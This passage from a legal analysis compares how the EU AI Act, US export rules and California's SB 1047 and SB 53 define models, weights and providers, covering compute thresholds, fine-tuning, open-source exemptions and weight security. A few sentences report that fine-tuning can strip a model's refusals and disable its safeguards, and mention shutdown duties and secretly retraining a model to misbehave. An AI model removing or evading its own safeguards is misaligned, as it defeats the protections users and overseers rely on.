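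The Act labels dangerous models as posing *systemic risk*, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The dense version of the example model takes 12 times that many operations to train, and the sparse version 1.2 times. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notice may therefore be due before any weights exist.

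The company can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. The presumption concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this standard will rise as models improve. The company has a fair chance of showing that the sparse model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, is no longer among the most advanced, but a poor chance of showing this for the dense model. It can't succeed by pointing to its safety filters, because the Commission treats them as reducing a risk that still exists. The company has to comply while it waits for an answer. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

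### The threshold for general-purpose models

"Significant generality" is too vague for a developer to check, so the European Commission set an indicative criterion. A model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. With the usual formula, such a model reaches it after

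10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

or 17 trillion. The example model exceeds the threshold 1,200 times over. Models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations ordinarily have only the Article 53 duties.

The criterion can wrongly include or exclude a model, and the Commission allows for exceptions. In one of its examples, a model trained to transcribe speech using 10²⁴ operations produces text and is well over the 10²³ threshold, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one thing. Models trained with that much compute that only play chess, forecast the weather or sharpen images are also outside the definition. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

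The AI Act therefore treats narrow models very differently than the export lists do. The export lists are more likely to cover the small network for a chipmaking machine than a general chatbot. The AI Act attaches duties to the chatbot's model itself, but none to the small network until somebody builds it into a system. Even then, the manufacturer has high-risk duties only if the system falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

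### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Recital 97 accepts that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when the person who does so becomes a provider. The European Commission answers that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses a third of the operations that went into the original model. For the example model the limit is

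(1.2 × 10²⁶) ÷ 3 = 4 × 10²⁵

The law firm that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of contracts uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations and is nowhere near it. To reach the limit, it would need

(4 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ tokens

which is 13 trillion, or a third of the original training data. The number of parameters cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the test amounts to a third of the original tokens, whatever the size of the model. The Commission chose a relative limit partly for this reason, so that people who modify small models and people who modify large ones would get equal treatment. (The allowance for fine-tuning in the former US entry 4E091 was a quarter of a benchmark that moved with the best open model.)

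Someone who can't find out or estimate the original training figure uses a fixed limit instead. This is a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Suppose a firm adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations to the example model. If the Californian company has disclosed its training figures, the firm is far below the limit of 4 × 10²⁵. If the company has kept them secret and the firm can't estimate them, the same work makes the firm a provider. This seems hard on the firm, which has no control over what the company discloses.

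A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

The test also has a gap when several firms work on a model in turn. Suppose one firm adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to the example model, and a second firm adds another 3 × 10²⁵ to the result. Together they have added half as much training as the original model received. The first firm is below its limit of 4 × 10²⁵. If the second firm measures its work against the model it started from, its limit is a third of 1.5 × 10²⁶, or 5 × 10²⁵, so it is below its limit too. Neither would then become a provider unless the Commission returned to the general question of whether the model has changed significantly.

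Sun and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the number of operations is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. A very long training run may change little that matters, while a short one that uses little compute can remove a model's refusals. The test would then miss the modification that regulators have most reason to worry about. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes the criterion as forward-looking.

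The Commission's reasons for the limit offer a better defence. It holds those who make large changes to a model responsible because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the model's risks. This implies that the original developer can foresee smaller changes, such as someone removing its refusals, and should account for them in its own risk assessment. That works well enough for a developer with systemic-risk duties, but nobody has a comparable duty for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

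Sun and colleagues describe two other tests that researchers have proposed. One would measure how far the model's behaviour has changed. The other would sort modifications by type, treating light fine-tuning and new system prompts as insubstantial, and heavy fine-tuning and jailbreaking as substantial. Both are closer to the real concern than a count of operations, but a small firm would find them much harder to apply.

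It can also be unclear who modified a closed model. A customer may fine-tune the example model by uploading data through the company's API, without holding the weights. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the customer modified the model. This is one of the few places in the EU scheme where possession of the weights matters.

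### Bare weights, adapters and quantised copies

Sun and colleagues propose to fill the gap in the definitions by treating a model as trained parameters together with their architecture, which specifies exactly how to use them. A system is then one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and whatever connects them. They test these definitions on a large language model. Its weights are part of the model, but a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) and a database that the model uses while answering are not, because neither consists of trained parameters, even though both can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

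On this definition, a bare weights file is not quite a model, because it doesn't specify the operations. But it would be odd if a developer could avoid Article 53 by leaving out a short configuration file, particularly when the architecture is public and anyone can write the missing file. A court would probably treat the weights file as the model, since it is the product of the training and recipients can easily supply the rest. The developer has a better argument that the file is not a model if the architecture is secret and the file is useless without it, but then the developer has no obvious reason to release the file.

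Adding generic inference code doesn't obviously turn the model into a system, because the code only carries out the operations that the architecture specifies, but adding a web page where people can type questions probably does. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that researchers who put a demonstration online may have published a system without meaning to. It adds that uploading a model to certain repositories could have the same effect, presumably because some of them let people try it in the browser. A scientist could then come under the rules for systems because of a feature that the repository added.

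The distinction has mattered more since 2 December 2026, when a ban took effect on supplying certain AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this ban to the Act, and it covers systems. Someone who posts only the weights of an image generator could argue that they have supplied a model, and that the ban applies to whoever adds the interface.

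The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. A regulator could reasonably answer that connecting weights to a free interface is hardly significant. The recitals of the Omnibus also mention open-source releases as one way of distributing a system. But the text still requires a system, so the person who posted the weights would have a real defence.

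Sun and colleagues count an *adapter*, the small additional file that some fine-tuning methods produce, as part of the model, because it consists of trained parameters and does nothing without the original weights. Somebody who publishes only an adapter hasn't supplied a whole model, so the natural question is whether the training behind it exceeded a third of the original. Training an adapter skips most of the work of adjusting the original weights, which reduces the cost from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4. For the example model, the limit of 4 × 10²⁵ would therefore take

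(4 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4 × 5 × 10¹¹) = 2 × 10¹³ tokens

or 20 trillion. Nobody trains an adapter on that much data, so its maker will practically never become a provider under the ordinary test.

How the Act treats a *quantised* copy depends on who made it. If the Californian company quantises its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, because it counts everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's development. The company must update its documentation but doesn't have to start again. If a hobbyist quantises the published weights and reposts them, the hobbyist doesn't become a provider, because quantising takes almost no training operations. A firm that builds on the hobbyist's copy may then have documentation that describes the original accurately but the copy only roughly.

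### Criticism of the split

*It's complicated* (2025), a paper on fairness and discrimination rules in the Act, concludes that the relationship between model and system "remains legally unresolved". Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted. Over several years, the OECD described a model as a representation of the outside world, as a component of a system, and as anything that turns inputs into outputs. These inconsistencies did little harm in documents with no legal force, and the OECD stated that its definition deliberately left liability aside. The EU then used much the same vocabulary to assign legal duties.

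The usual reply is that the split follows a real division of labour. The company that trains a model knows about its data and general abilities, while the company that builds a product knows who will use it and for what. A criminal case illustrates the point. In September 2025, as Sun and colleagues recount, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write such material came from the model, but the court looked at their own actions, including their changes to the system prompt and safety settings.

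The reply is less persuasive when one company provides both the model and the system, because it can choose where to put its safeguards. Article 55 requires the provider to reduce the risks of the *model*, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepts input and output filters as a way to do this, though filters ordinarily belong to the system. This is sensible for a model that customers reach only through an API. But if the company later publishes the weights, the filters don't come with them, and some of the risk reduction it relied on is lost.

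Filters can also make the definition unclear, because many are small trained networks with their own parameters. Sun and colleagues propose that trained parts belong to one model when they produce a single result together and can't do so separately. A filter that works on its own would then be a separate model. Under this approach, if Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights and differed only in such filters, they would be two systems built on one general-purpose model. The US Commerce Department, however, listed them as two models.

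Sun and colleagues suggest that the Commission add a definition to its guidelines, which it can update without new legislation. They don't think the Act itself needs amending. So far the Commission has deliberately interpreted "model" broadly instead, because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. This broad reading suits a developer that keeps improving its own model, but is less helpful to two companies that disagree about which of them changed the model and which only built a product around it.

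### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can show compliance by following the code of practice or, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes, by other adequate means.

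The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, did not change the definitions of model and system or Articles 51 to 55. Its best-known change postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table above. The more important changes for models concern supervision.

The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office also becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council made exceptions for areas with their own regulators, including medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by the police, courts and banks.

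The AI Office therefore supervises both the example model and the company's own chatbot, so the boundary between them no longer affects which authority is in charge. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties to make a company cooperate. A French authority supervises the Lyon firm's app, but the AI Office supervises the model inside it. If a patient gets a dangerous answer, somebody first has to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in what the firm built around it.

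Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the supplier will give. Under the Omnibus, breaches of this duty can now also lead to a fine. The duty covers narrow models as well as general-purpose ones. A company that sells a small diagnostic network to the maker of a medical scanner has no duties under Article 53, but it will need such an agreement once the rules for high-risk products apply in August 2028.

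## The EU AI Act: which duties open release removes

Publishing a model's weights takes them entirely outside US export rules, but under the EU AI Act, open release removes only three of a developer's duties, and none for the most capable models. A company that posts weights for Europeans to download, even for free, ordinarily has the same duties as any other provider unless it shows that it qualifies for the exemption.

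### The exemption step by step

The relief is in Article 53(2), which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. A developer can check the conditions in this order:

1. The licence must be free and open-source, and must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.
2. The parameters (including the weights), information on the architecture and information on usage must all be public.
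3. The model must not have systemic risk.

For the second step, the European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a firm needs to build it into a system. Everything published must be clear enough for people to use and modify the model. A weights file posted without a configuration file or a description would fail this step.

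A developer that passes all three steps doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for firms that build on its model. Under Article 54(6) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a developer from outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there, who would otherwise have to check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and deal with the AI Office.

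| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Removed | Remains |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Removed | Remains |
| EU representative, for developers from outside the EU | Removed | Remains |
| Copyright policy | Remains | Remains |
| Public summary of training content | Remains | Remains |
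| Cooperation with the authorities | Remains | Remains |
| Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Never applied | Remains |

The duty to cooperate matters more now that the AI Office has begun sending formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An exempt developer that received one might have to supply facts about its training that it had never been required to record.

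### "Software and data, including models"

Recital 102, which explains the exemption, begins with the words "Software and data, including models" (ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*). This is the closest the Act comes to classifying a model, and the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that every model is partly software and partly data, with the architecture in code and the weights as numbers, or that some models are software and others are data.

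More likely, the drafters just wanted to leave nothing out. In the European Commission's *Recital 103*, the same phrase introduces a list that includes "tools, services or processes", and a service is hardly software or data. Recitals aren't binding, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) treats this one as a sign of what the legislators intended.

Article 53(2) refers to "information on" a model's architecture and usage, but it lists the parameters directly. An export lawyer would recognise that information as the kind of thing that counts as technology, while the weights look more like the item the information is about. This wording is only a hint, since the Act has another purpose and wouldn't bind anyone applying an export list.

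Copyright raises a related problem. The European Commission understands open-source licensing as licensing that "makes use of copyright", but it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in weights. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out that weights are not source code, and that developers and lawyers haven't agreed whether ordinary open-source licences can govern them. If there is no copyright, a permissive licence gives people permission they didn't need. Refusing the exemption for that reason would be perverse, because the public would be even freer to use the weights than the developer intended. The Commission also describes a licence more loosely, as a grant of permissions on stated terms, a description that doesn't depend on copyright.

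### Why the weights must be public but not the training data

Under Recital 102, a model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public "should be considered" highly transparent. The public information then replaces the documents that a closed developer would have to write. But Recital 104 acknowledges that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on or how it respected copyright. So open developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training content.

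There is also a practical reason, which the recitals don't mention, why the exemption doesn't require developers to publish their training data. Few large models could qualify if it did, because training sets usually contain text that the developer has no right to republish, and often people's personal details.

An exempt developer can skip documentation that covers the training and testing process, the results of evaluations and, according to the European Commission, the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Releasing the weights does not fully replace this documentation, because nobody can work out from a weights file how much electricity was used to train the model or which tests it failed during development.

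### Testing real licences

The Act doesn't define a "free and open-source licence", so most of the detail comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The licence must let users do as they like with the model, except that it can require them to credit the developer or to use comparable terms if they pass the model on.

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences written for software. Both pass the first step because they require little more than keeping the notices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an MIT licence, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in 2025.

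Meta's Llama licences do not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The Commission lists this kind of cap as an example of a disqualifying term, even though almost no company has that many users. The same weights are probably "published" under US export controls, where restrictions on use don't matter.

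Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), for its Kimi K2 model, is a more borderline case. It adds one term to the standard MIT text. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The Commission disqualifies *usage restrictions* triggered by scale, but this is a duty to give credit, which recital 102 allows. A licence that required everyone to display the name would be stricter and would still have a good chance of qualifying as open source, so it would be odd if this milder one failed. Still, a prominent on-screen label goes further than the usual copyright notice in a file, and a strict regulator might object.

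Kimi K3 is an easier case. It does not qualify as open source under the Act, because the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include separate commercial licences for specific uses. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can resell the model as a cloud service, and that nearly every such platform exceeds this threshold.

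A list of forbidden uses can go either way. The guidelines allow safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A ban on designing biological weapons should pass. A ban on training competing models should not, because it protects the developer's business. (The general statement on usage in the same guidelines, read alone, would exclude both.)

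Research-only licences don't qualify for the open-source exemption. A university that gives its model away but doesn't want companies to profit from it may not need the exemption, because a release outside any commercial activity isn't a placing on the market. A company that releases a model for research only is more likely to need it, since its release is more likely to count as commercial.

### Sign-up forms, delays and paid hosting

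To keep the exemption, the developer can't charge for the model, whereas under the US export rules it could sell the download and still have published the weights. The European Commission also treats payment in personal data like a charge, for example when the developer collects email addresses at the download page and gives them to its sales team. The Commission accepts user verification as a reasonable security measure if it doesn't unfairly exclude people, such as by country of origin.

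Suppose the example company posts its weights for free and also sells access to the model on its own servers. The Commission doesn't count this as monetising the model, because the paid service is optional and the free copy works without it. But Recital 103 withholds the exemption from components monetised through "technical support or other services, including through a software platform", and a court could apply those words to the company's hosting business. The Commission's reading seems more sensible, since otherwise hardly any company could afford to publish a model. It may also be more lenient towards the same business than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is.

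If the company hosts the model only on its own platform and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there, the exemption doesn't apply, both because the model is monetised and because its weights aren't public.

Many developers offer a model only through their own platform for a short time before they release its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the release of the weights on 27 July. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared on 23 October with weights promised for 4 November. A developer that follows this pattern in Europe has a closed model on the market for nearly two weeks. During that time it needs the documentation and the representative, so it has to do most of the work the exemption would have spared it.

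It is harder to tell whether the exemption applies when a company publishes a quantised copy of its model and sells access to the original. People can use and modify the copy, and the guidelines allow "premium versions of the model". But the Commission regards the copy and the original as the same model, and some of that model's information is still private. The exemption probably still applies if the free copy is nearly as good as the original, but that becomes doubtful if the copy mainly serves to advertise the original.

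| Release | Does it meet the licence and publication conditions? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MIT licence | Yes, with adequate usage information |
| Kimi K2, MIT licence with a display duty for large products | Probably |
| Kimi K3, separate agreement for larger cloud resellers | No |
| Llama models, cap of 700 million monthly users | No |
| Any model for research use only | No |
| Free weights with optional paid hosting | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
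| Model available only on the developer's paid platform | No |

In practice, many people who post models online may not have checked any of this. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, suggests that some publishers leave out compliance information because they assume the exemption covers them, and that the assumption is often wrong. It cites earlier research in which fewer than half of the models had a *model card*, the page that describes a model and its uses. Without a card or something equivalent, the usage information is probably missing. (The study also lists information about training among the conditions, but Article 53(2) doesn't ask for it.)

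### Why systemic-risk models lose the exemption

According to recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's duties. This is sound as far as risk is concerned. Publishing the weights tells people a good deal about a model, which is an argument for less paperwork, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer and may well make it more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says open weights help research and innovation, but warns that people can more easily modify such models for harmful purposes.

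It is less obvious why these developers must also write the documentation and appoint a representative, since the law could have added the risk duties and kept the rest of the exemption. The best explanation is that the documentation includes test results, which the AI Office needs to judge whether the developer has dealt with the risks.

The dense version of the example model is far over the threshold for systemic risk. If the Californian company publishes it under the MIT licence, the company still owes every duty in the right-hand column of the first table.

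The sparse version, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, is just over the 10²⁵ threshold. If the company persuades the European Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced, the model loses its systemic-risk status and the exemption applies as soon as the company is notified. The company would still have to maintain a copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities, but its other duties would end, so it has good reason to ask early.

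The margin is thin enough for the estimate itself to matter. The Commission accepts an estimate of training operations that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. Suppose that before training the company had honestly predicted 9.5 × 10²⁴:

1.3 × (9.5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 1.24 × 10²⁵

The estimate puts the model below the threshold, although the true figure is within the margin. The low estimate wouldn't help the company for long, because it has to keep counting compute during training and notify the Commission once it sees that the total will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

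Kimi K3 probably exceeds the threshold as well. Willison gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the model would reach 10²⁵ operations by using

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁰ parameters

for each token. That is 56 billion, or 2 percent of the total, which is low even for a sparse model. Moonshot would then gain nothing under Article 53(2) by switching to a standard MIT licence.

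### Duties that outlast control of the weights

Developers of systemic-risk models have to reduce risks throughout a model's life, but after an open release they can no longer change the copies that other people hold. If the example company discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can publish a safer version and ask people to use it, but those who want the dangerous ability will keep the old one.

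Developers therefore have to do most of the useful work before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the firms that build on their models. Testing the model as released is not enough, because others will retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

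Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This is harder to undo than a filter because every copy of the weights lacks that knowledge, although somebody with the right data could teach it to the model.

Developers must also track and report serious incidents. A company that hosts its model can check its logs, but a developer gets no logs from copies run on private computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests some indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, modified copies that people post publicly, and warnings shared between developers, but accepts that these don't fully make up for the missing logs. Developers can also put identifying marks in the weights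 or the output, though these are harder to preserve once other people control the model. The reporting duty should probably be read as covering only what a developer can reasonably find out, because a stricter reading would make open release of these models a breach in itself.

Open release changes the developer's cybersecurity duty. The European Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, but they can no longer be stolen once anyone can download them. Security is still important before release, because a thief who leaks the parameters early also cuts short the developer's testing.

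Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask a developer to recall a model from the market. Recalling an open model has the same limits as the bans debated in the United States, because hosting platforms can remove the model but private copies will keep working.

A developer can also acquire these duties after releasing a model. If the Commission designates a smaller open model as having systemic risk, perhaps because it proves unexpectedly capable, the duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. By then the weights may have been public for months. The developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

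### Open-source systems and components

Article 2(12), as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 2*, separately exempts AI *systems* released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 (the bans) or Article 50 (the transparency duties).

This exemption removes very little in practice, although it applies to the whole Act and Article 53(2) lifts only a few duties. A chatbot that anyone can download, interface included, isn't exempt because it falls under Article 50. If the firm in Lyon published its medical app under the MIT licence, the high-risk rules would still apply as they do to a closed app. The exemption mostly covers software such as a tool that sorts photographs by date, and the Act imposes almost no duties on such systems even when they are closed.

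Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, so it does not cover someone who posts only weights, because a model is not yet a system. Both exemptions can apply to the same release. A company that publishes a model together with a chat interface has to check Article 53(2) for the model and Article 2(12) for the interface and everything else around the model.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the open-source exemptions are "not blank cheques". The exemption in Article 25(4) concerns the written agreement that suppliers of components for high-risk systems ordinarily need. It covers people who publish components under an open licence, but not if the component is a general-purpose model, as the European Commission's *Recital 89* explains. Someone who publishes a small diagnostic network therefore needs no agreement. The Californian company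 does need one if a manufacturer builds its published model into a medical scanner. Since the company may never learn that the manufacturer exists, the manufacturer would presumably have to make contact first.

### Whether the exemption is too wide or too narrow

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) objects that the missing definition of "free and open-source" invites *open-washing*, in which a company calls its model open to get the legal benefit but gives the public little in return, because it holds back parts of the model or limits access with forms and restrictive licences. The guidelines of July 2025 addressed much of this by excluding user caps, research-only terms and compulsory payments. However, they don't bind the courts, and a developer can still withhold its training data and training code.

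inno3's *Open Source and AI* concentrates on that last point. It calls the Act's idea of open source minimalist, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. A defender can reply that the Act excuses open developers from a few documents, and that reproducibility is a lot to ask in return. This is fair, but it doesn't meet the narrower complaint that some of those documents contain facts the weights can't reveal. Requiring exempt developers to publish a page on training, testing and energy use would deal with most of that complaint at little cost.

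*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which appeared before the guidelines, argues that a loose definition of open source could let capable and risky models escape scrutiny. It adds that a strict one, requiring developers to release their data, would expose most open-weight models to the full duties for systemic risk and might discourage their release. Both claims overstate the licence's effect, because the systemic-risk duties apply to any model that poses such risk, whatever its licence, and to no others. A strict definition would require the developer of an ordinary open model to prepare two sets of documents and perhaps appoint a representative, which would be a nuisance for a large company but a burden for a volunteer project.

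Researchers complain that the exemption is too narrow to protect them. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* points out that an open licence gives only partial relief for general-purpose models and none for high-risk systems, and that computer scientists often get licensing wrong when they share code on GitHub. Someone who forgets to attach a licence has granted no rights and so can't use the exemption. The danger is smaller for purely academic work, because many such releases aren't commercial, and greater for a laboratory that works with a company, where the line between research and commercial supply is harder to draw.

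The exemption also does not cover the strongest open models, which are the ones most people want to use. It mainly helps developers of general-purpose models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. As training runs grow, more open models will pass the upper threshold unless the Commission uses its power to raise it. Raising it would restore the exemption for those models but also end the presumption that their developers owe the safety duties.

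## US AI statutes: weights as something to be guarded

California and New York require developers to keep other people from stealing or altering model weights, whereas the EU AI Act requires developers to publish them to qualify for an exemption. Both states define a weight by what it does inside a model, so their laws can be applied without deciding whether it is software, technology or data.

### A definition that outlived its source

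The wording goes back to President Biden's order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order, as NTIA quotes it, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output in response to inputs. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government who owned and held the weights and how they were protected.

NTIA reused the definition in its report on open models and included several kinds of weights, such as those of fine-tuned models and *checkpoints*, which are copies a developer saves partway through training.

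President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A second order, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to identify actions taken under the revoked order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. That had no effect on state legislators, who had already borrowed the definition.

The states added that a weight is a number "adjusted through training". A network also contains numbers that developers choose by hand, such as constants that scale a layer's output. Those would fit the federal wording but not the states' version. (The former export entry 4E091 likewise covered only values learned in training.)

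### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

California first tried to regulate the most advanced models with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model, according to the California Legislature's summary.

The bill's final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered their *derivatives*, which included unmodified copies and lightly fine-tuned ones. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For the example model, that compute threshold is a quarter of the compute used in the original training, slightly lower than the European Commission's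 threshold of a third.

Critics said the shutdown duty would end open release, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the duty covered only models under the developer's control, and the final text met the objection by including that limit.

Another provision, harder on open models, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable a disaster. A company publishing weights would have had to consider what a malicious fine-tuner might do with them, and filters on its own servers would not have addressed that risk. The bill would have allowed open release in general but could well have prevented it for a model with dangerous abilities, which supporters would say was the purpose.

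Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty. A July 2025 amendment would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The version Newsom signed doesn't require this disclosure.

### Whose weights California's law covers

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds its definitions on top of each other:

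- A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning.
- A *model weight* is "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs.
- A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to.
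- A *large frontier developer* also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The small network that controls a chipmaking machine therefore has no "model weights" under California's definition. Neither does the sparse version of the example model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Checkpoints are a harder case. The dense model crosses the threshold after

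10²⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10²⁶) ≈ 83 percent

of its training. A thief who copies a checkpoint at 80 percent gets most of what the finished model can do, but on a strict reading hasn't taken the weights of a frontier model. The better reading probably includes the checkpoint. The act counts someone who has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model as a frontier developer, so the drafters seem to have thought of an unfinished model as a frontier model already.

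Fine-tuners mostly fall outside the act. If a law firm trains the published example model on its contracts, the resulting model has taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train in total. The firm is still not a frontier developer, because it used only about 3 × 10²¹ of those operations and the definition covers a developer who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶. The act also does not count operations that went into producing training data generated by another model. The smaller successor discussed under 4E091 therefore counts for only 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations in California, compared with 1.78 × 10²⁶ under BIS's rule, which adds the example model's own training.

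California's act defines an AI *model* in almost the same words that the EU uses for an AI *system*, so the European dispute about where a model ends and a system begins has no direct counterpart there. The act defines *deploy* as making a model available for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software", and it uses the same phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk. The word "other" implies that a model is itself software, though the drafters probably didn't intend this, and no duty in the act depends on it.

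### The duty to secure weights

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document setting out how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The duty covers threats from insiders as well as outsiders, including an employee copying the weights to a portable drive or secretly retraining the model to misbehave.

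California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard and lets the developer choose its security measures, whereas the 2025 export exception specified dedicated storage devices and windowless server rooms. If the example company writes in its framework that only forty named employees can access the weights, and then gives sixty access, it has violated that framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, so the company has an incentive to promise little.

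The company can redact details that would help a thief, as long as it explains the redaction where it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the act as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify what they say. The act provides little verification of weight security, since it requires no outside audit. The most likely check is a report from an employee, because the act protects staff who work on the risk of safety incidents if they report a violation, and ignoring the published security practices is a violation.

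"Unreleased" is ambiguous, but it probably still covers a model's weights after customers can use the model through an API. The adjective describes the weights, and the developer of a hosted model hasn't released them. It would also be perverse to end the duty when the model has proved valuable enough to steal. A developer might argue that the duty does end then, because the act requires developers to publish a model's "release date" when they deploy it.

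### Thefts that nobody has to report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies the example model's file and nobody gets hurt, the company doesn't have to report it to the state.

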